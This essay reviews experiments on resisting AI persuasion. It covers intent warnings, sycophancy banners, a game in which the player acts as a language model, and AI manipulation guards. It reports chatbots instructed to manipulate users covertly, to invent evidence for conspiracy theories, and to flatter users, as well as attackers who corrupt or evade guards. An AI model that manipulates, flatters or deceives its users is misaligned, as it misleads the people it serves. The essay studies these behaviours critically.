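But the notices about training data worked, even though they also described an accident (ChatGPT "might inadvertently reflect" the other party's views). Perhaps people resist a chatbot when they have some reason to think it is not on their side, whether because someone is secretly using it to persuade them or because it reflects their political opponents' views. This is partly guesswork, because the experiments used different topics and different models.

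### Arguing back

The usual explanation for these results comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn a lot about how others try to influence them, but they use that knowledge only when they recognize an attempt. A patient who thinks a leaflet comes from a doctor tries to understand it. If the same patient learns that a drug company wrote it, they apply what they already knew about how companies persuade people and start to wonder what the leaflet leaves out.

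On this view, intent disclosure works because it prompts people to argue back, at least in their heads. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing than those who had seen only the AI label, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not significantly angrier. But participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so those who noticed that their opinion had barely moved might have inferred that they had argued back.

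DiGiuseppe and Robison have better evidence because they looked at what people wrote during the conversation. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the strongest notice wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, too, people who knew the chatbot's aim sent slightly more messages than those who had seen no notice (3.4 against 3.0). So warned people don't simply stop listening, which was a worry about any defence that works by reducing how much people change their opinions.

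However, recognizing an attempt to persuade isn't enough by itself. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot about one and a half standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic, but it had still moved them by 21 percentage points. Maybe they recognized the attempt too late, after they had taken in the arguments. A warning before the conversation lets people question each argument as it comes up.

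People who want to resist persuasion by AI have to decide which of its many claims to challenge. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies give people less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue against them.

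People don't seem to choose well. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Costello and colleagues, who told AI models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in experiments with 3,996 Americans, found no consistent advantage for the truth in how far average belief moved. Participants even rated the AI that argued *for* the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. (A later correction could undo the damage, which is encouraging.)

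If people can't tell which claims are false, a warning that makes them argue more will also make them argue with true claims. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in response bias rather than discernment.

### When the chatbot takes your side

Counterarguing also needs something to argue against. A sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them, doesn't provide it.

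Someone who hurt a friend by leaving them out of a holiday might ask a chatbot whether they did anything wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a conflict like this with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair it. The AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

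Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

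The plain AI banner had no effect. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made people less inclined to use it again. But they did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right (the estimates were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations), and they did not make people more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

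The paper's title overstates the result a little. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and that they would count a warning as ineffective only if the margin of error excluded an effect that large. For participants' conviction that they were in the right, the margins reach 0.19 and 0.20, so by the researchers' own rule that result is inconclusive. The drop in trust also wasn't much larger than the drop in conviction, so the contrast between the two partly reflects which estimates happened to reach statistical significance. And because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the experiment can't show how much influence the chatbot had for a warning to remove.

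Still, the banner stayed on screen for the whole conversation, so its poor result needs explaining. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and that people tend to think biases affect others more than themselves. Another reason is that people can resist a persuader by finding fault with what it tells them, but to resist a flatterer they have to supply the friend's side of the story themselves, and the banner doesn't help with that. A chatbot that asked how the friend would describe the holiday might help, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models should ask more questions before validating anyone.

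Better reasoning might not be enough to protect people either. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated perfectly rational users and found that an agreeable chatbot could make even them confident of something false. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, warning the simulated users did not fully solve the problem. These findings depend on the simulation's assumptions.

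### Playing the part of the model

All these notices take seconds to read. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried something closer to a lesson. In their game, LLMimic, the player takes the role of a language model and goes through the three main stages of its training:

1. In pre-training, the player predicts the next word of a text, and sees how stereotypes in the text (such as that nurses are women) end up in the model's output.
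2. In supervised fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating model answers. One task is to write messages that persuade someone to lose weight.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the player picks the better of two acceptable answers, and learns how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

A score shows whether each choice made the "model" better or worse, and an AI tutor answers questions. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

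The 274 American participants then talked with one of three chatbots built on ChatGPT. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them by any means and without naming a cause, and one helped them book a hotel while highlighting certain "featured" hotels. People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot was designed to persuade them to do.

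A 42% drop in the odds of giving in is a smaller percentage drop in the share of people who gave in. If half of the comparison group gave in, 42% lower odds would mean that 37% of the players did. That is still a useful reduction, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 4% to 65% lower odds.

LLMimic has one clear advantage over the warnings, which is evidence of transfer, in the sense that players had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. The game had not featured hotels or charities, and nobody told the players that the next chatbot would try to persuade them.

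It is less clear what the players learned. Fan and colleagues hoped that understanding how a model works would make people more critical of it, but the game also taught persuasion techniques and had players write persuasive messages, much as *Bad News* does with misinformation. Either the lessons about AI or the practice with persuasion could explain the result. Players rated their own knowledge of AI somewhat higher than the comparison group did (55 versus 51 on a scale that goes up to 70). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain why the players were harder to persuade.

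### What happens to good arguments

LLMimic players were also less likely to donate to a real charity, Save the Children. They gave in less often in all three situations, whether the chatbot was collecting for charity or just trying to get their money, and someone who resists both equally has not learned to recognize manipulation.

Fan and colleagues see a hint of a more encouraging result in the amounts given. Among the people who gave anything, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the game may have changed who gave. If it put off half-hearted donors, the average gift would rise even if nobody became more generous. The difference could also easily be chance, because each combination of lesson and chatbot had fewer than 50 people on average, and only some of them gave.

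The evidence from DiGiuseppe and Robison is more worrying. Everyone in their experiment believed something that most economists reject, and ChatGPT had instructions not to make up evidence, so their 28% is a reduction in accurate correction. Without a notice, 34% of people abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% after the strongest notice. About one person in eight therefore kept a mistaken belief because of an accurate notice made up of a few sentences and a photograph. This means politicians who call an AI biased can keep their supporters from being corrected, whether or not the charge is fair.

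A warning about intent may do less harm than a charge of bias. In *Just the Facts*, the AI's debunking of conspiracy theories was only about a sixth less effective when people knew that it would try to change their minds. If intent warnings halve the effect of one-sided political persuasion but weaken accurate debunking only this much, they come close to doing what we want. But that experiment could have failed to detect a halving of the debunking effect too. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on beneficial persuasion and leave this to future work.

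It is also unclear how much of the persuasion that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented was worth preventing. Their chatbot hid its aim, which made its influence manipulative, but it argued with facts and evidence. Some of the six points that the disclosure removed may have come from good reasons that people would have accepted from a neutral source.

Honestly disclosing the aim does have one advantage over a general warning. People would see the disclosure only when a chatbot has instructions to persuade, so they wouldn't have to become warier of every other chatbot. But a manipulator has a strong incentive to leave it out. Disclosure would also hurt honest campaigns, including a health agency's campaign for vaccination, since participants who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures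 to be binding and open to audit. Audits seem feasible, because a covert instruction has to affect the chatbot's replies, and Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could look for changes in its answers to the same questions.

### A reminder or a skill?

In all of these experiments, people talked to the chatbot in the same session as the notice or lesson, and no participant had a later conversation without a new warning. The results therefore show what people can do when they have just been told to be careful.

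Reminding people that a chatbot can have an agenda is useful. Most people probably know this already, and a timely reminder gets them to act on it. The effect doesn't need to last if the reminder is repeated, for example through a notice at the top of every conversation or a second AI system that flags manipulation turn by turn. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a notice they see every day.

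The protection may also matter less over time, because AI persuasion fades. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of the AI's effect remained when they questioned people again, mostly about ten months later. If the same share remains elsewhere, a disclosure that prevents six points of persuasion today would make a difference of about one point by then, though still close to six points in an election next week.

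Any skill people gain may not last, since the effect of prebunking can fade within days unless they practise right away. The warnings have an advantage here because arguing with a persuasive chatbot is a form of practice, and people who have just done so might remember the warning better than people who only read it. LLMimic also makes players practise, but on the model's side of the conversation.

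However, Orchinik and Rand also found that participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly after the warning. They welcome this as a sign that the warning is well targeted and doesn't put people off AI altogether. But someone who had absorbed the lesson that any chatbot might have instructions to manipulate them should probably trust chatbots in general a little less. The lack of a significant drop could mean that people applied the warning to the conversation in front of them and then forgot it.

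## Is it enough to have an AI guard, even if people come to depend on it?

If the effect of a lesson or a warning wears off, one alternative is protection that is always on. Spam filters already do this for email. They stop most fraudulent messages before anyone reads them, and few people think everyone should learn to do without them. An AI guard could offer similar protection for news and conversations by pointing out manipulation. People who rely on it might get worse at noticing manipulation themselves, but this would matter little if the guard were reliable and always available.

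### A guard with inside information

The most impressive result for a guard comes from DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues built to flag a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open the reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

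Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim by 15.3 points out of 100 in the ordinary window and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. This figure may understate the guard's effect. The system offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, so some of the rise in both groups may be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for two points in each group, the guard removed about 90% of the chatbot's actual influence.

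However, DISARM took its tags from plans that the manipulative chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic it would use and the aim it would serve. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of disclosure separately from the difficulty of detection. They had also tried using a language model to find the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than guessing. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what a guard can do when it has access to the manipulator's plans, which a guard on someone's phone won't have.

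Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so a guard that tagged every reply might have done just as well. The opening notice may also explain much of the effect, since a one-off warning can remove a good part of a chatbot's influence by itself. People with DISARM rated the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and capable. This chatbot deserved the lower ratings, but false alarms could also lower the ratings of an honest one. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and a guard flags 90% of the manipulative replies and 5% of the honest ones. In 10,000 replies, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. People would soon learn to ignore the tags, or they would start to distrust good advice.

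It is also unclear whether DISARM taught its users anything, because the experiment never tested them without it. There are a few hints in the chat logs, where about 40% of the messages from people with DISARM showed no resistance and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that awareness doesn't always lead to pushback. But the conversations averaged about eight messages, and people sent the first three before the notice appeared, so much of the cooperation may have come before they had any reason to resist.

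Smith and colleagues also worry that a guard that works well could become a "protective honeypot", because exposing manipulation may implicitly reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so nobody could do the safest thing, which was to leave. Those with DISARM still moved slightly in the chatbot's direction, so someone who stays for a hundred messages because of the guard could end up more influenced than someone who gets annoyed and leaves after five. Smith and colleagues therefore want guards to offer a way out, such as a different chatbot or a source that isn't an AI.

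### How reliable are the guards people already have?

Many people already treat ordinary chatbots as guards. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* describes a poll in which 43% of the voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots did fairly well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

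The chatbots were also less likely than ordinary search results to leave a story unchallenged, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly didn't.

But the test contained only false stories, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got full marks. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them, too. If the chatbots could find those fact-checks or similar ones online, their scores are a poor guide to how they would handle a rumour in its first hours. NPR reports that the researcher Morgan Wack found AI tools make more mistakes when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

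Some of the failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a French magazine that had never published it, but mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A careful reader would have caught the caveat, but people who depend on a guard presumably don't read that carefully.

Chatbots have also made mistakes on routine questions. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that voters type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers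 were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR, along with NPR's own smaller test, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Other tests found higher error rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, though only 12% could have seriously misled a voter. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests asked different questions and counted different things as errors. The most relevant figure for someone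 who depends on a guard is the share of answers that could lead them to do the wrong thing, which was 6% in one test and 12% in another.

A guard's quality also depends on the user's language. Gardner reports that 32% of answers to Spanish voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. In an audit by NewsGuard, chatbots repeated false claims that favoured China 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. (Some of its prompts imitated people who were deliberately trying to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates.)

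### Whose guard is it?

An AI guard can also have the same bias as its maker. When NewsGuard tested five Chinese AI models on ten false pro-China claims from 2025, the models repeated the claims 40% of the time in English, with almost identical results in Mandarin.

Anyone who can write a chatbot's instructions can turn it from a guard into a manipulator. In experiments, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time to persuade people of a conspiracy theory those people were unsure about, and allowed the models to invent evidence.

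| Model | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +21 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. Developers can therefore build a model that is hard to turn against its users, but the other three hadn't done so. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief from about 12 points to under five, and hardly affected the model's ability to debunk.

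The remaining five points are a problem for guards. Claude changed people's views at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, with about half the share of false claims. GPT-4o could still persuade some people of a conspiracy theory while mostly telling the truth, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers can't flag an accurate claim, and suspect that AI systems built to detect deception will have similar trouble. A guard that only checks facts would miss this kind of persuasion, and would also clear the used-car dealer.

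AI guards may work better after the manipulation has happened. When a second AI rebutted the false claims from the first, belief fell by 19 points and ended up lower than before the experiment. But this second AI had the same advantage as DISARM. The researchers had told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI went through the false claims one by one. In real life, people have to notice the deception before they can ask an AI to correct it.

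### The guard people would choose

People with a bad AI guard may not switch to a better one, because they don't necessarily prefer the assistant that judges best. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

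Participants who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher than those who talked to a more critical one. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The word "dependence" in the paper's title goes a little too far, since the researchers asked about trust and intentions after a single conversation and didn't track anyone's habits. But companies that train their models on users' ratings would have a reason to keep the flattery. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a similar finding from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs or decisions, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

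A flattering guard would be worse than a merely inaccurate one because its mistakes would follow the user's prejudices. It would point out the tricks of politicians the user dislikes and be less critical of other politicians. Someone who asks whether their sister is manipulating them might get a yes because they seem to expect that answer. In either case the user would have little reason to complain, so neither the user nor the company would learn of the mistake.

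### In defence of depending on others

It can be reasonable to rely on other people's judgment instead of one's own. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that nearly everything a person knows rests on trust in other people. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to take their colleagues' word for most of it, yet it would be odd to say that nobody knew the result. Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes the less rational choice. A layperson who insists on judging the evidence about a vaccine personally will probably judge it worse than an immunologist would.

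People also often benefit from giving up a skill. Hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand, and the time they would have spent practising has gone into something more useful. The schoolchildren in Bihar needed six hours of teaching, plus homework, to get moderately better at spotting manipulation. If a guard spotted it equally well, most adults would have better uses for those hours.

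*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) offers a way to judge when handing over a task becomes dangerous. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Someone who leaves a guard to check photographs may still decide what to care about, whom to vote for and which guard to use. But the paper also argues that control requires an accurate picture of the world. A person who sees the news only through a guard can't use that news to check whether the guard is reliable.

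### What can go wrong

Hardwig's argument applies only when people have good reason to think that the expert knows better. They can judge a human expert by training, track record and what rival experts say. Judging an AI guard takes similar work, and people can lose that skill or never acquire it. Komissarov tries to teach it in his courses on AI by having students decide whether to accept each AI answer, verify it or take the question to a human expert. He argues that students need to have been fooled by AI themselves, preferably when little was at stake, because hearing about its mistakes isn't enough. This is plausible, but his evidence so far consists of informal observations of his own students.

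This skill is less demanding than spotting every trick, because people could find out how reliable their guard is by looking up only some of its answers, such as one in twenty. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, recommends an even easier check: asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He finds that the second answer is usually better. Asking again helps with careless mistakes, but probably not with a guard that has been instructed to mislead.

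Attackers can also corrupt a guard through the sources it reads. Lawfare describes sites such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which look like local American newspapers but carry Russian propaganda. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading AI models repeated stories from one such operation about 32% of the time. The chatbots in the 2026 NPR test did better, though the questions were different, but Claude still cited state-aligned media more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

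Finally, people who use the same guard will make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that a million people see each of 100 false rumours, and each person falls for 40% of them. A typical rumour then fools 400,000 people. If everyone uses a guard that catches 85 of the rumours, and believes whatever it lets through without checking, those 85 fool no one and the other 15 fool the whole million. The average falls to 150,000 people per rumour. But nobody is left to object to the 15 rumours the guard misses, one of which might arrive the day before an election. Without the guard, 600,000 people could have seen through each of them and told the others.

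An attacker can also test rumours on the guard in private and release only those it fails to catch, so good average performance is not very reassuring. Using several different guards would help. Gardner reports that accuracy depended more on which AI service voters asked than on what they asked, so a voter who asked two services the same question would sometimes have got conflicting answers, which would at least have been a reason to check an official website.

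### Teaching people or steering them

Guards can protect people in different ways. In a 2017 article on how governments can help people make better decisions, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguished *nudging* from *boosting*. Nudging steers people by changing how their options appear, as when a canteen puts the salad before the chips. Boosting builds people's competence to make their own choices, for instance by teaching patients to read medical statistics. One way to tell them apart is to see what lasts after the intervention ends. When the canteen puts the chips first again, people will probably go back to eating them, but patients who have learned to read statistics can still use that skill at another hospital.

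A guard that hides suspicious posts is steering people, while one that asks for the user's own judgment before it explains a trick is meant to boost their ability to spot tricks themselves. DISARM looks like boosting because it explains the tactics and leaves the response to the user, but it could be steering, since its whole effect might disappear once the tags are gone.

Boosting isn't always better than steering, because it takes time and attention that many people won't give. Steering also protects people who are tired, busy or uninterested, but they can't tell when a guard starts steering them somewhere else. A guard that secretly hid posts would itself come close to manipulation, since people couldn't examine its reasons. Spam filters reduce this problem by putting what they catch in a folder the user can open, and a guard for news could do the same.

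### How often does the guard have to be there?

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a guard makes up for lost skill. Suppose someone notices 60% of manipulation attempts on their own. They get a guard that catches 85%, and after a year of relying on it, they notice only 45% without it. If the guard is present for a share *a* of the attempts, the total share caught is

0.85*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*) = 0.45 + 0.40*a*

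This is more than the original 0.60 if *a* is above 0.375. So the person is better off with the guard if it is there for more than three attempts in eight. In general, the break-even share is

(skill before − skill after) / (guard's detection rate − skill after)

The answer depends heavily on how good people were to begin with. In the table, the guard always catches 85%.

| | Noticed alone, before | Noticed alone, after | Guard must be present for more than |
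|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is easily fooled | 30% | 25% | 8% of attempts |
| The person above | 60% | 45% | 37.5% of attempts |
| A professional fact-checker | 80% | 65% | 75% of attempts |

The guard's quality matters too. The chatbots in NPR's test debunked propaganda about 75% of the time. If the guard caught 75% of attempts, the person in the middle row would need it to be there for half of all attempts, and the fact-checker would be better off without it even if it were always there.

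The assumed loss of skill is pessimistic for most adults, since no study has established that occasional help from AI causes a lasting loss. If there is no loss, the break-even share is zero, and any guard that catches more than the person does is worth having. But the model leaves out false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would look perfect.

### An attacker who picks the moment

Another assumption in the model is that manipulation arrives whether or not the guard is there. This is reasonable for spam or a rumour that goes out to millions, but a scammer targeting one person can wait until the guard is absent, or ask them to continue the conversation by phone. A guard in a chat window also can't help when the manipulation happens in person, such as in a car showroom.

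Suppose that a share *k* of all attempts comes from attackers who always find an unguarded moment, while the rest arrive at random. The person in the middle row then catches

0.45 + 0.40*a*(1 − *k*)

If the guard is present 90% of the time and no attackers wait for it to be absent, 81% of manipulation attempts are caught. If half the attackers wait, this falls to 63%, only slightly better than the 60% the person would catch if they had never had a guard. Once more than about 58% of attempts come from attackers who wait, the person would have been safer without the guard. If all attackers wait, the person faces every attempt alone and catches only 45%. Having the guard present 99% of the time would make no difference against these attackers, because they need only one gap.

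An AI guard with no gaps would defeat manipulators, but it would have to monitor people in every app, phone call and shop, which few people would want. It would also be a much more attractive target, because an attacker who corrupted it would have access to everything its users see and hear.

So a person facing an attacker who can choose when to strike is only as safe as their own unaided judgment. This makes a guard that boosts the person's own judgment more valuable than the averages suggest. If using a guard raised their own detection rate from 60% to 65%, they would be better off whenever the attacker struck, with or without the guard. Even a small gain would help, as long as it lasted when the guard was absent.

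The guard could work towards this by holding back some of its tags until the user has made a judgment, at least when little is at stake. This would keep people in practice and show them how much they had come to depend on the guard. Some people need this much more than others. For the easily fooled person in the table, even an attacker who always finds the gaps gains only five percentage points from the guard's side effects, while the guard catches far more of everything else. That person should use the guard and not worry much about dependence. The fact-checker could lose 15 points of a skill that other people rely on, and would do better to keep practising.
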